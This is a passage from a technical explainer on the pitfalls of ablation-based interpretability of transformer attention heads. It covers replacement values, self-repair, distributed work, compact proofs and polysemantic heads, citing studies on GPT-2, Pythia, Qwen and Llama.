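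There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the head's mean output and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, uses the same approach with up to 1,000 training steps, but minimises the loss on the task's text instead of the distance from the intact model's predictions. A constant trained this way could make the model predict that text better than the intact model does.

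On the indirect-object task, optimal ablation had a much smaller effect than the usual methods. The table covers attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small. Its last column gives the rank correlation with a more careful test, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names.

| Method | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with the same-sentence test |
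|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

If the argument is right, the replacement value caused about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation effect on this task and almost nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect. Zero ablation also produced a noticeably different ranking of the components.

The choice of ablation method also changed how whole circuits compared. Under mean, resample and same-sentence ablation, automated searches found circuits that were smaller than the hand-built one and had 84–85% less error. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. Li and Janson count this in their method's favour, since the hand-built circuit came from a careful study of the mechanism. Their argument assumes that the hand-built circuit is nearly right, and Zhang and colleagues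 later weakened it by finding that the circuit reproduced few of the model's mistakes.

Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, since every constant may mislead later components a little. The constants are also fitted to the task, so although they can't carry information about a particular sentence, they could, for instance, push the model towards names on every sentence. The averages in the original indirect-object test could do the same.

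### A replacement that hid the difference between circuits

A bad replacement value can also make a test useless. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn labels from examples in a prompt. Each example is a sentence followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow. The score, called the margin, is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

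To test whether the heads they had identified were enough, they kept those heads at the final arrow and replaced the output of every other head there, about a thousand heads in Qwen3-4B. The table gives the margin in nats for prompts that used rare words as labels.

| Heads kept | Others replaced with averages over ordinary text | Others replaced with outputs from a matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
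| All | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| The identified heads | −0.79 | 0.67 |
| A random set of similar size | −0.83 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.82 | 0.19 |

When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the identified heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. These averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' actual outputs as averages over the test prompts. Gao and Gao explain that replacing so many heads with such values gives the late layers a residual stream unlike any they have encountered. When the replacements were averages over matched prompts, the identified heads were clearly better, keeping 0.88 nats. The identified set had grown from 67 to 79 heads between the two tests, but 12 extra heads are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

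Matching is also easy to get wrong. In an early version of the test, Gao and Gao took each replacement from the next prompt in their dataset, which often contained the same sentences with different labels. For prompts with made-up labels, the replacements therefore contained the correct grouping of the sentences, and the 79 heads seemed to do 0.49 nats better than the full model. With properly matched prompts, they did 0.28 nats worse.

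After further searches, they enlarged the set to 189 heads and judged the circuit complete in the layers that matter. On rare-word labels, its margin was 1.26 nats above the full model's, because many of the heads they had replaced normally work against the right label. The circuit clearly contains enough to do the task, but its margin is more than twice the model's, so it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour closely and isn't faithful in the usual sense.

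### Self-repair

Replacement values mostly make a head look too important. Self-repair usually makes it look less important than it is, because later components, such as the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit, partly make up for the ablated head within the same forward pass. McGrath and colleagues (2023), who called self-repair the Hydra effect, found it when they ablated whole layers on a dataset of factual statements.

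Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether it also happens on ordinary text when only one head is missing. They began with the head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside anything later components do with that output. They then ablated the head and compared two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

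Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and its output from an unrelated text adds nothing. If nothing else in the model reacted, resample ablation would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several GPT-2 and Pythia models and in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still did some harm. It also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had a significant direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. Scaling up the measured drop by a fixed percentage therefore can't correct for self-repair.

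Part of it comes from normalisation, which researchers often treat as a technicality. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$, which is larger when the stream is larger. A head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes it larger. Ablating the head lowers the factor to $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head whose output goes straight to the logits,

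$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. Because of the 2% change in scale, the drop is less than half of the head's direct effect.

The change in scale hides less of the head's contribution in the loss than in the logit, because it amplifies the other tokens' logits too. Suppose the correct token's closest rival has a logit of 12 and the head doesn't affect it directly. Before the ablation, the correct token leads by 3. Afterwards, the logits are 14.79 and 12.24, so it leads by 2.55. Without the change in scale, it would have led by 2.5. The change in scale therefore raises the correct token's logit by 0.29 but its lead by only 0.05, and the loss depends on the lead. Rushing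 and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of the self-repair they measured, but its share of the repair in the loss could be much smaller.

The type of ablation also affects how often the scaling factor falls. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the factor fell 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

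Self-repair also happens because some MLP neurons partly cancel what earlier components have written. When a head is ablated, these neurons have less to cancel, so the logit partly recovers. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons do most of this, though different ones on different prompts. Copy suppression works in the same way, and McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on one narrow task to it.

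A small drop therefore doesn't show that a head is idle. The head may add 0.5 to the correct logit on every run, while other parts of the model would add most of that if the head were removed. The drop fairly measures how much the model depends on the head, but it is a poor guide to what the head does when it is present.

To separate the head's contribution from compensation by later components, a researcher can ablate the head while holding all later components at their values from the intact run. This works well for a head that writes to the logits. For a previous-token head, it has the same flaw as a pattern-preserving ablation, because it stops the induction head from reacting. Letting the induction head react also allows other heads to compensate. It is better to ablate the possible substitutes as well, as in the minimality test for the indirect-object circuit.

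### Work spread over many heads

Single-head ablations can also give small effects when nothing compensates. If 20 heads each contribute a little, removing one costs only a little.

Gao and Gao found this pattern in their labelling task. Removing any one head in the upper layers lowered the margin by at most 0.14 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.09 in Llama-3.2-3B. But Qwen has many reader heads, which attend from the final arrow to the labels of similar examples and copy them. Removing 20 of these together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, about as much as the intact model's margin of 0.68 on prompts with twelve examples. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed the margin by 0.02.

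The effect was even harder to see in Llama. Of the 288 heads tested there, 271 changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats when removed individually. Gao and Gao then picked the 24 heads whose removal had helped most and removed them together on new prompts. The margin rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. The new prompts matter because the top 24 of 288 small, noisy effects will include some that are high by chance.

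Adding up the effects of removing heads separately does not reliably give the effect of removing them together. In two of Qwen's layers, removing a group of heads together lowered the margin by 0.36 nats, although their separate effects added up to a drop of only 0.01. Removing some of these heads alone raised the margin, but this no longer happened once the others were gone.

Gao and Gao first explained the large number of heads by their limited output. No head directly added more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a difference of 1.3 nats needs at least seven. If this were the only reason, amplifying a few heads should make up for removing the rest. Removing 17 of the 20 readers caused a drop of 0.89 nats on rare-word labels. Multiplying the output of the other three by four still left a drop of 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made the drop larger. The removed heads had therefore supplied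 information that the other three lacked, although hardly any of them looked important when tested alone.

### Zeroing something other than the head

All of this assumes that the code removes the intended head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), a single-author preprint on two small models, describes an easy way to get this wrong.

Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The model joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by an output matrix, which gives the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. If $z_h$ is what head $h$ produces and $W_O^{(h)}$ is its part of the matrix, the layer's output is

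$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

Setting the 64 numbers in $z_h$ to zero removes only head $h$. But software libraries make it easier to change $y$, the output of the whole layer. Every number in $y$ can contain contributions from all 12 heads, so setting a block of 64 numbers in $y$ to zero removes part of each head's output instead of removing one head entirely.

Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared it with the correct method on a simple copying task. The model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, gave similar results. The preprint gives no estimate of how many published results contain the error. A short automatic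 test can rule it out by checking that only the intended head's 64 numbers change.

### Scores with no room to move

Huang also shows how accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small got none of 200 simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. On the copying task, its accuracy was 99.5%, but its average log-probability for the right word was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. An ablation that lowered the log-probability by 0.41 nats would reduce that probability to about 29%. If the right word still ranked first, accuracy would not change.

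Log-probability registers such changes, so it is the better score in both situations, but it needs more careful interpretation at the floor. GPT-2 small gave the right sums an average log-probability of −7.44 nats, or a probability of about 0.06%. A head may change this number by affecting how readily the model produces digits, without helping it to add.

### Matched controls

A large drop means little unless we know the effect of removing other heads. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and then measured their effects on 100 others. Ablating one of the five caused an average drop of 0.412 nats. The average was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the five, and neither did any of the 1,000 sets from the same layers (p = 0.001 for each comparison).

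This is good evidence that the five heads matter for copying, but it doesn't show that they specialize in copying. To test that, Huang subtracted each head's effect on the additions from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 nats across the five heads, so ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats. Random sets of heads gave a difference at least as large 7.8% of the time (p = 0.078). In a larger test with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The heads selected in DistilGPT2 did pass (p = 0.001), so the failure in GPT-2 small doesn't apply to the method in general.

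The location of the heads is another reason for doubt. The copying task is close to a minimal test of induction, but three of the five heads are in GPT-2 small's first layer. Induction heads depend on a head in an earlier layer, so these three can't be standard induction heads. Ranking heads by the size of the drop and labelling the top ones "induction heads" would therefore mislabel at least these three, though Huang doesn't do this. Early heads may matter for almost any text, and since the study used only zero ablation, some of the 0.412 nats may come from the zeros themselves.

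### Changing the answer instead of damaging it

Another check on general damage is to ask whether a head can move the model's answer in a predictable direction. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse. They measured how far this changed the model's preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct. Zeroing a group of heads might shrink the change simply because it disrupts the model. They therefore also replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from the opposite condition, which should shift the preference by as much as the real change in symbols does:

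$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the normal difference between the two conditions, and $\Gamma$ is the shift that the replacement causes. If $\Delta$ is 2, a shift of 1.5 scores 75%, and a shift of 3 scores 50% because it overshoots $\Delta$.

When all the Bs came first, a single head did well on both tests. Zeroing it removed 91% of the difference, and replacing its output gave a match of 97%. When all the Cs came first, Li and colleagues needed twelve heads. Zeroing them removed 66% of the difference, and replacing their outputs gave a match of 76%. A set of twelve chosen only for how much its removal mattered had a larger effect when zeroed, 70%, but a lower match, 65%. So the heads whose removal did the most damage were not quite the same as the heads that best carried the information.

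They then selected eight heads using only symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers, and ablated them on a different task. In that task, the model reads sixteen written reports and says whether more of them support one state than another. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Because the replacement test leaves the rest of the model running, it can't show that the selected heads would be enough on their own.

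## Why agreement on the test inputs leaves the mechanism open

Even if a researcher avoids all of these problems and measures a head's contribution exactly, two heads can follow different rules and give identical outputs on every test input. In that case, no ablation on those inputs can show which rule the model uses.

### Two heads that ablation cannot tell apart

Two invented heads, P and R, have the same OV circuit. At a given position, each can attend to the previous token and nine others, including the current one. Head P gives the previous token a score of 6 and the others a score of 0, so the softmax puts $e^6/(e^6+9)$, or 97.8%, of its attention on the previous token. Head R uses the same scores, except that it gives one rare symbol a score of 10.

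| Head and text | Attention to previous token | Attention to rare symbol | Attention to all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| P or R, no symbol | 97.8% | | 2.2% |
| P, symbol earlier in the text | 97.8% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| R, symbol earlier in the text | 1.8% | 98.2% | Under 0.1% |

On texts without the symbol, heads P and R produce the same outputs. Zero ablation replaces those outputs with the same zeros, mean ablation with the same average, and resample ablation with the same outputs from other texts. All three therefore have the same effect for P as for R. Redwood's idealised attention pattern would also recover the same percentage for both. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish mechanisms that agree on the test inputs either, as the program that compared reciprocals showed. Recording more of the model's activations doesn't help, because they are all identical too.

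"Attends to the previous token" describes P well on any text, but it is wrong for R whenever the symbol appears somewhere other than the previous position. A researcher can tell the heads apart only by testing them on text that contains the symbol or by examining their weights.

### How much a clean test rules out

Even a large random sample will probably miss the symbol. If the symbol occurs in one input in 100,000, a test on 1,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if the test does include it, the researcher could easily miss the error in the average. If the explanation is off by 5 nats on that one input and exactly right on the other 999, the mean error is 0.005 nats. If the measured effects normally vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the mean of 1,000 inputs has a standard error of about 0.016 nats, roughly three times the mean error.

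Checking inputs one by one is better, and it allows a precise conclusion. If the explanation fails on a fraction $r$ of the test distribution, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent samples is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 inputs without a failure, a researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The symbol is 300 times rarer than that, appearing in about one in 100,000 inputs. To lower the limit to that rate, the researcher would need about 300,000 inputs without a failure.

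This is a special case of a more general result. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about how a network computes. They define an information distance, $D^*$, as the evidence that each trial provides, on average, against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. The trials can be interventions as well as ordinary runs, and the definition assumes the best available mix of them. A procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim, and that confirms a false one with probability at most $\alpha$, needs on average at least

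$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For the claim that an explanation fails on less than a fraction $r$ of inputs, when it in fact never fails, $D^*$ is $-\ln(1-r)$, or about $r$. At 95% confidence, $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the cost is again about $3/r$.

If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. This happens with P and R when the inputs never contain the symbol. A researcher who suspects that the symbol matters can tell P and R apart with one well-chosen text, but must first think of the symbol.

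All of this concerns failures on the test distribution. For a different distribution, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much more often the new distribution produces the troublesome inputs. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the test distribution, $q(x)$ its probability in the new one, and $\varepsilon(x)$ the size of the explanation's error on $x$, which can't be negative. Then

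$$\mathbb{E}_q[\varepsilon] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\varepsilon(x) \;\le\; \Big(\max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_p[\varepsilon].$$

Suppose the explanation is off by 5 nats on every text with the symbol and correct elsewhere. Its average error on the test distribution is 0.00005 nats. If one in ten new texts contains the symbol, the largest ratio of new to test probability is 10,000 and the bound is 0.5 nats, which equals the average error on the new texts. If the new distribution includes inputs that the test distribution never produces, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no finite limit. The bound also requires absolute errors, since signed errors can cancel.

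Predicting how the head behaves on unfamiliar inputs requires a further assumption, for example that its scores depend only on position. Testing more inputs from the same source can't establish that assumption.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

Nobody trained head R, so it doesn't show whether training produces such differences. He and colleagues provide evidence that it does, at least in which parts of a network carry the answer. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find where each network stored its answer, they copied the values of a few hidden units from a run on another sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set of units that worked more than 90% of the time contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and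 four in one.

Language models show similar differences. Three models of the same family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest sufficient set of attention heads had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in each of the others. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which explanation of the heads is right. The models may still use the same algorithm, since it could run in either two heads or three.

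Unlike P and R on ordinary text, these networks differ internally on the test inputs, so interventions can tell them apart. The number of interventions needed depends on the claim. He and colleagues needed between 32 and about 45,000 to establish that some small set of heads was enough, and 100,000 to 300,000 to establish that no pair was enough, because they had to rule out every pair in the model. The usual shortcut is to estimate each set's success rate on a batch of prompts and judge the claim from those estimates. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this shortcut accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts per set and 16% of the time with 2,000.

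### How a head finds the previous token

Previous-token heads can also differ in mechanism, because a transformer has several ways to find the preceding position. In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first layer at each position is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, used this to split the first layer's attention scores into parts without running the model on any text. If $e$ is a token vector, $u$ a position vector, $W$ the head's QK matrix and $b$ a bias, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is, before the usual scaling,

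$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + u_i W u_j^\top + u_i W e_j^\top + e_i W u_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,u_j^\top}{\sigma_j}.$$

The factors $\sigma$ come from normalisation. Of the two terms that contain only positions, one rises steadily towards the current position and the other oscillates. After the softmax, their sum puts most of the attention on the last few tokens.

The token terms can favor the same position for a different reason. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". In head 7 of the first layer, the token that "iens" matches best, out of a vocabulary of 50,257, is "sap", followed by the "Al" of "Aliens". In ordinary text, the token just before "iens" is usually one of its partners, so a head that attends one position back would attend to the same token as a head that matches the other half of the word. The two heads would attend to different tokens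 if "sap" came several positions earlier and something else came just before "iens".

Like head R, head 7 also tends to favor rarer tokens. Its term $b\,e_j^\top$, which raises or lowers a token's score whatever the current token is, has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency. Kamoda and colleagues don't report a rare token overriding the preference for nearby positions, so head R remains hypothetical, but head 7 shows that a head in a trained model can prefer both nearby tokens and rare ones.

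GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens. In one first-layer head, the term that compares positions becomes nearly flat when the current token is the 1,024th, probably because training never scored a prediction made there. A researcher who tested the head only on short passages would not see this.

*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* tests the effects of position and token vectors separately in a two-layer model without MLP layers. With only position vectors as input, the previous-token head put nearly all its attention on the previous token. With only token vectors, it put nearly all its attention on the marker that opens each text. With both, it divided most of its attention between the previous token and the opening marker, and the current token and the token two places back received about 7% each.

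The opening marker also mattered for induction. When a pair of random tokens, A and B, followed the marker and A appeared again later, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055. When A replaced the marker at the start of the text, that probability fell to 0.0000072. The previous-token head's attention to the first position looked normal in the full model, so the failure must come from what that head wrote or how the induction head used it. Tests whose texts all begin with the marker can't reveal this failure.

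Heads in later layers can use information that earlier heads have written. If a researcher averages GPT-2 small's position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share a vector, its main previous-token heads still attend to the preceding token, so they don't rely on the original vectors to tell neighbours apart. Part of the missing position information comes from early heads that spread their attention over all the tokens available to them. Because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the output of these heads changes with position.

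L2H2 and several similar heads use this information indirectly. Their scores rise with position, which alone would give the current token the highest score. But these heads also give low scores to tokens that match the current one, so the previous token scores highest.

Suppose, for illustration, that a token's score rises by 2 with each position and falls by 8 if the token matches the current one. At "eaten" in "She had eaten", the scores are 2 for "She", 4 for "had" and −2 for "eaten", which matches itself, so "had" receives 88% of the attention. At the second "had" in "She had had", the previous token also matches the current one, so the scores are 2, −4 and −2, and "She" receives 98%. Repeated tokens do disturb these heads in GPT-2 small.

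L4H11 works differently from the other previous-token heads. It attends to the previous token far more sharply, and its scores have a distinct peak one position back. It appears to combine signals that the earlier previous-token heads have left in the residual stream. Averaging the accumulated position information in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damages that head's attention pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 has little effect on L4H11's pattern.

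"Previous-token head" accurately describes both L2H2 and a head that looks up the preceding position directly, but the two mechanisms fail under different conditions. A test set without repeated tokens couldn't distinguish them.

### Checking every input

A researcher can test a small enough model on every possible input instead of a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running all of them takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

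Checking a language model on every possible input is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens. It also would not reveal the mechanism, because it treats the model as a black box. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to establish a guarantee about its behavior on all inputs with much less work.

Heads P and R are a small example. Each head's score for a token depends only on which token it is and whether it is the previous one, so a researcher can list about 100,000 scores instead of running $10^{47}$ texts. For P, the previous token always scores 6 and every other token scores 0, which proves that P puts 97.8% of its attention on the previous token in every ten-token text. For R, the list includes a score of 10 for the rare symbol, which the researcher can find without having suspected it. In the worst case, all nine other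 tokens are that symbol, and the guaranteed attention on the previous token falls to $e^6/(e^6+9e^{10})$, or 0.2%.

Gross and colleagues first worked out how their models find the largest number. The head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times the weight of the one below it, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They then turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths.

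| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Separate the QK and OV circuits and assume the worst order | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the preference for larger numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Running every input takes about four million times as much computation as the proof in the second row. The proof works because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each token. If the model gives the right answer when all the competing tokens are the same number, and does so for each number that occurs among them, it also gives the right answer when they are mixed. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

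Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as "pessimal ablation". A proof sets whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that would do most harm, whereas optimal ablation uses the constant that does least harm. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore lower than the real accuracy. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the proof can't rule out failure on the other 4.7% of inputs, but the model may still get them right.

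A high guarantee doesn't by itself show that the explanation is right, since running the model on every input gives the highest guarantee without any explanation. The length of the proof matters too, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was generally higher for models whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. We would expect this if the guarantee reflects how well the explanation fits.

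### Choosing between rival explanations

Compact proofs have helped with a dispute about mechanism. Two teams had studied small networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects, and had attributed different algorithms to them. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) looked at the same kind of network and found structure that both teams had missed. Proofs based only on the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee of accuracy. A proof based on the new explanation ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

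The guarantee was weaker for the other 55% of networks. The explanation may be incomplete for them, or the proof may have allowed for more error than the omitted details cause. The threefold saving is also modest, although the task has only 14,400 possible inputs.

These networks and the number-comparing transformers are simple enough to write the proof by hand. Proofs are harder for MLP layers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one in a transformer that adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had established what this layer does by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons work like the narrow rectangles that approximate the area under a curve. They used this to bound the error with a computation that takes time proportional to the number of parameters.

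### Why the proofs don't yet reach language models

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle. In the number-comparing models, Gross and colleagues could closely approximate the matrix of attention scores with a single simple pattern. But when they instead approximated each matrix that makes it up and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors in the real model mostly didn't combine that way, but nobody had a short argument that they couldn't. In a model with dozens of layers, worst-case errors have many more chances to multiply.

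*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, which is meant to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a second network that describes a model's activations in many layers as a combination of a few features at a time. In tests on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the guarantees were useful within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model, partly because the recipe has to treat some interactions between features as error.

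Other researchers have settled for guarantees that hold only near a particular input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits guaranteed to agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, but its experiments are on vision models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) deals with language models. It studies the simpler networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a model and make its features readable. Ladner and Althoff computed an upper limit on how far such a stand-in can depart from the original when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. In one layer of GPT-2, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive the rewording. This may be partly due to the model itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next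 token 21% of the time.

Existing verification software can't handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately, on a region built from the activations that reworded sentences produced at that layer. Their limits apply to stand-ins for MLP layers and the residual stream. The researchers did not test descriptions of attention heads.

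## Does a head do the same job on all text?

A correct account of how a head works on one kind of text may cover only part of what it does. Researchers found an example while studying how a four-layer model without MLP layers completes Python documentation. Head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) acted as a fuzzy previous-token head in one part of a prompt, attending to the last few tokens, and as an induction head in another part of the same prompt. Researchers call a head polysemantic if it does several unrelated things in different contexts, and monosemantic if it does only one.

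To see what else head 1.4 did, the researchers recorded where it attended from every position in 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, which gave them about 5 million rows of attention weights. They assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern. Attention to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity, but many rows fitted none of the definitions. At line breaks followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows went unclassified. The researchers believed most of these came from another behaviour, in which the head attends to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

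They then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours. At the position where each behaviour occurs, they ablated the head's attention by making it attend only to the marker at the start of the text.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first | Average probability of right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, falling to 25% | 0.28, falling to 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, falling to 4% | 0.55, falling to 0.11 |
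| Attending to the last few tokens | 50 | 100%, falling to 80% | 0.87, falling to 0.40 |

The same change at other positions had little effect, so the damage came from the behaviour being tested. Someone who had run only one of these tests would have had good evidence for calling head 1.4 an induction head, an indentation head or a previous-token head, depending on the test. But the researchers made little progress on how the head produces each behaviour, so a single rule could still explain two or more of them.

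### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues describe heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". They identified these heads from the weights. For each token in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters, they calculated how attending to it would change the logits of the other tokens in its sequence. A head counts as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it raises the logit of the next item most. In Pythia-1.4B, L12H0 scored highest.

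To find out what L12H0 does on ordinary text, they sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They mean-ablated each head's direct contribution to the logits and picked out the predictions where L12H0 mattered more than any other head. They also measured how much of the total reduction in loss came from each behaviour on the predictions that L12H0 improved.

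| Behaviour | Example | Share of predictions where L12H0 mattered most | Share of loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | "14- and" → "15" | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| Acronyms | "Microsoft Test Manager (" → "MT" | 23.8% | 10.8% |
| Greater-than | Attends to "first", predicts "third" | 18.9% | 10.5% |
| Copying | Repeats an earlier token | Negligible | 11.7% |
| Other | | 14% | 28.7% |

On numbered lists, by contrast, L12H0 was the most important head in all 64 prompts that Gould and colleagues collected. A researcher who tested only numbered lists would have had no reason to doubt that "successor head" fully described the head.

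The table may overstate the number of separate jobs. The head's OV circuit generally favours later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so when the head attends to "first", the same weights that promote "second" also give "third" an advantage over earlier items. Succession and greater-than could therefore be one job, which would account for 62.3% of the predictions in the first column. Acronyms are harder to include because for them the head uses a word's first letter, not its place in a sequence.

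Even the head's main behaviour depends on which of its effects a researcher ablates. The table covers only L12H0's direct effect on the logits. When Gould and colleagues instead ablated its effects through later components, greater-than accounted for 12% of the loss reduction and succession for only 6.5%.

### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) examines all 144 heads in GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions, called features, from a large set. Features are often easier to describe than the original activations. For example, one feature is active when the current token appeared earlier in the text, followed by "board".

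They trained one autoencoder for each layer, using the outputs of all its heads joined into a single list. Each feature direction $d_i$ therefore has a slice $d_{i,k}$ for every head $k$, and the length of the slice indicates how much of the feature that head writes:

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the highest $h_{i,k}$ and looked at the text that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. They concluded that the other 130, about 90% of the total, perform at least two different tasks.

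This estimate is rough. The ranking uses only the autoencoder's weights, so it doesn't reflect how often a feature is active or how much it affects the model's predictions. Whether ten features are "closely related" is also a matter of judgement, and the researchers were strict. Eight of the heads they counted as polysemantic had only one or two features that didn't fit. In head 5.10, all ten features responded to the subject of the text and raised the logits of related words. The researchers counted this head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but they acknowledged that it could have a single general job. The estimate could also be too low, since a head whose top ten features are closely related may do something else that only its lower-ranked features would reveal.

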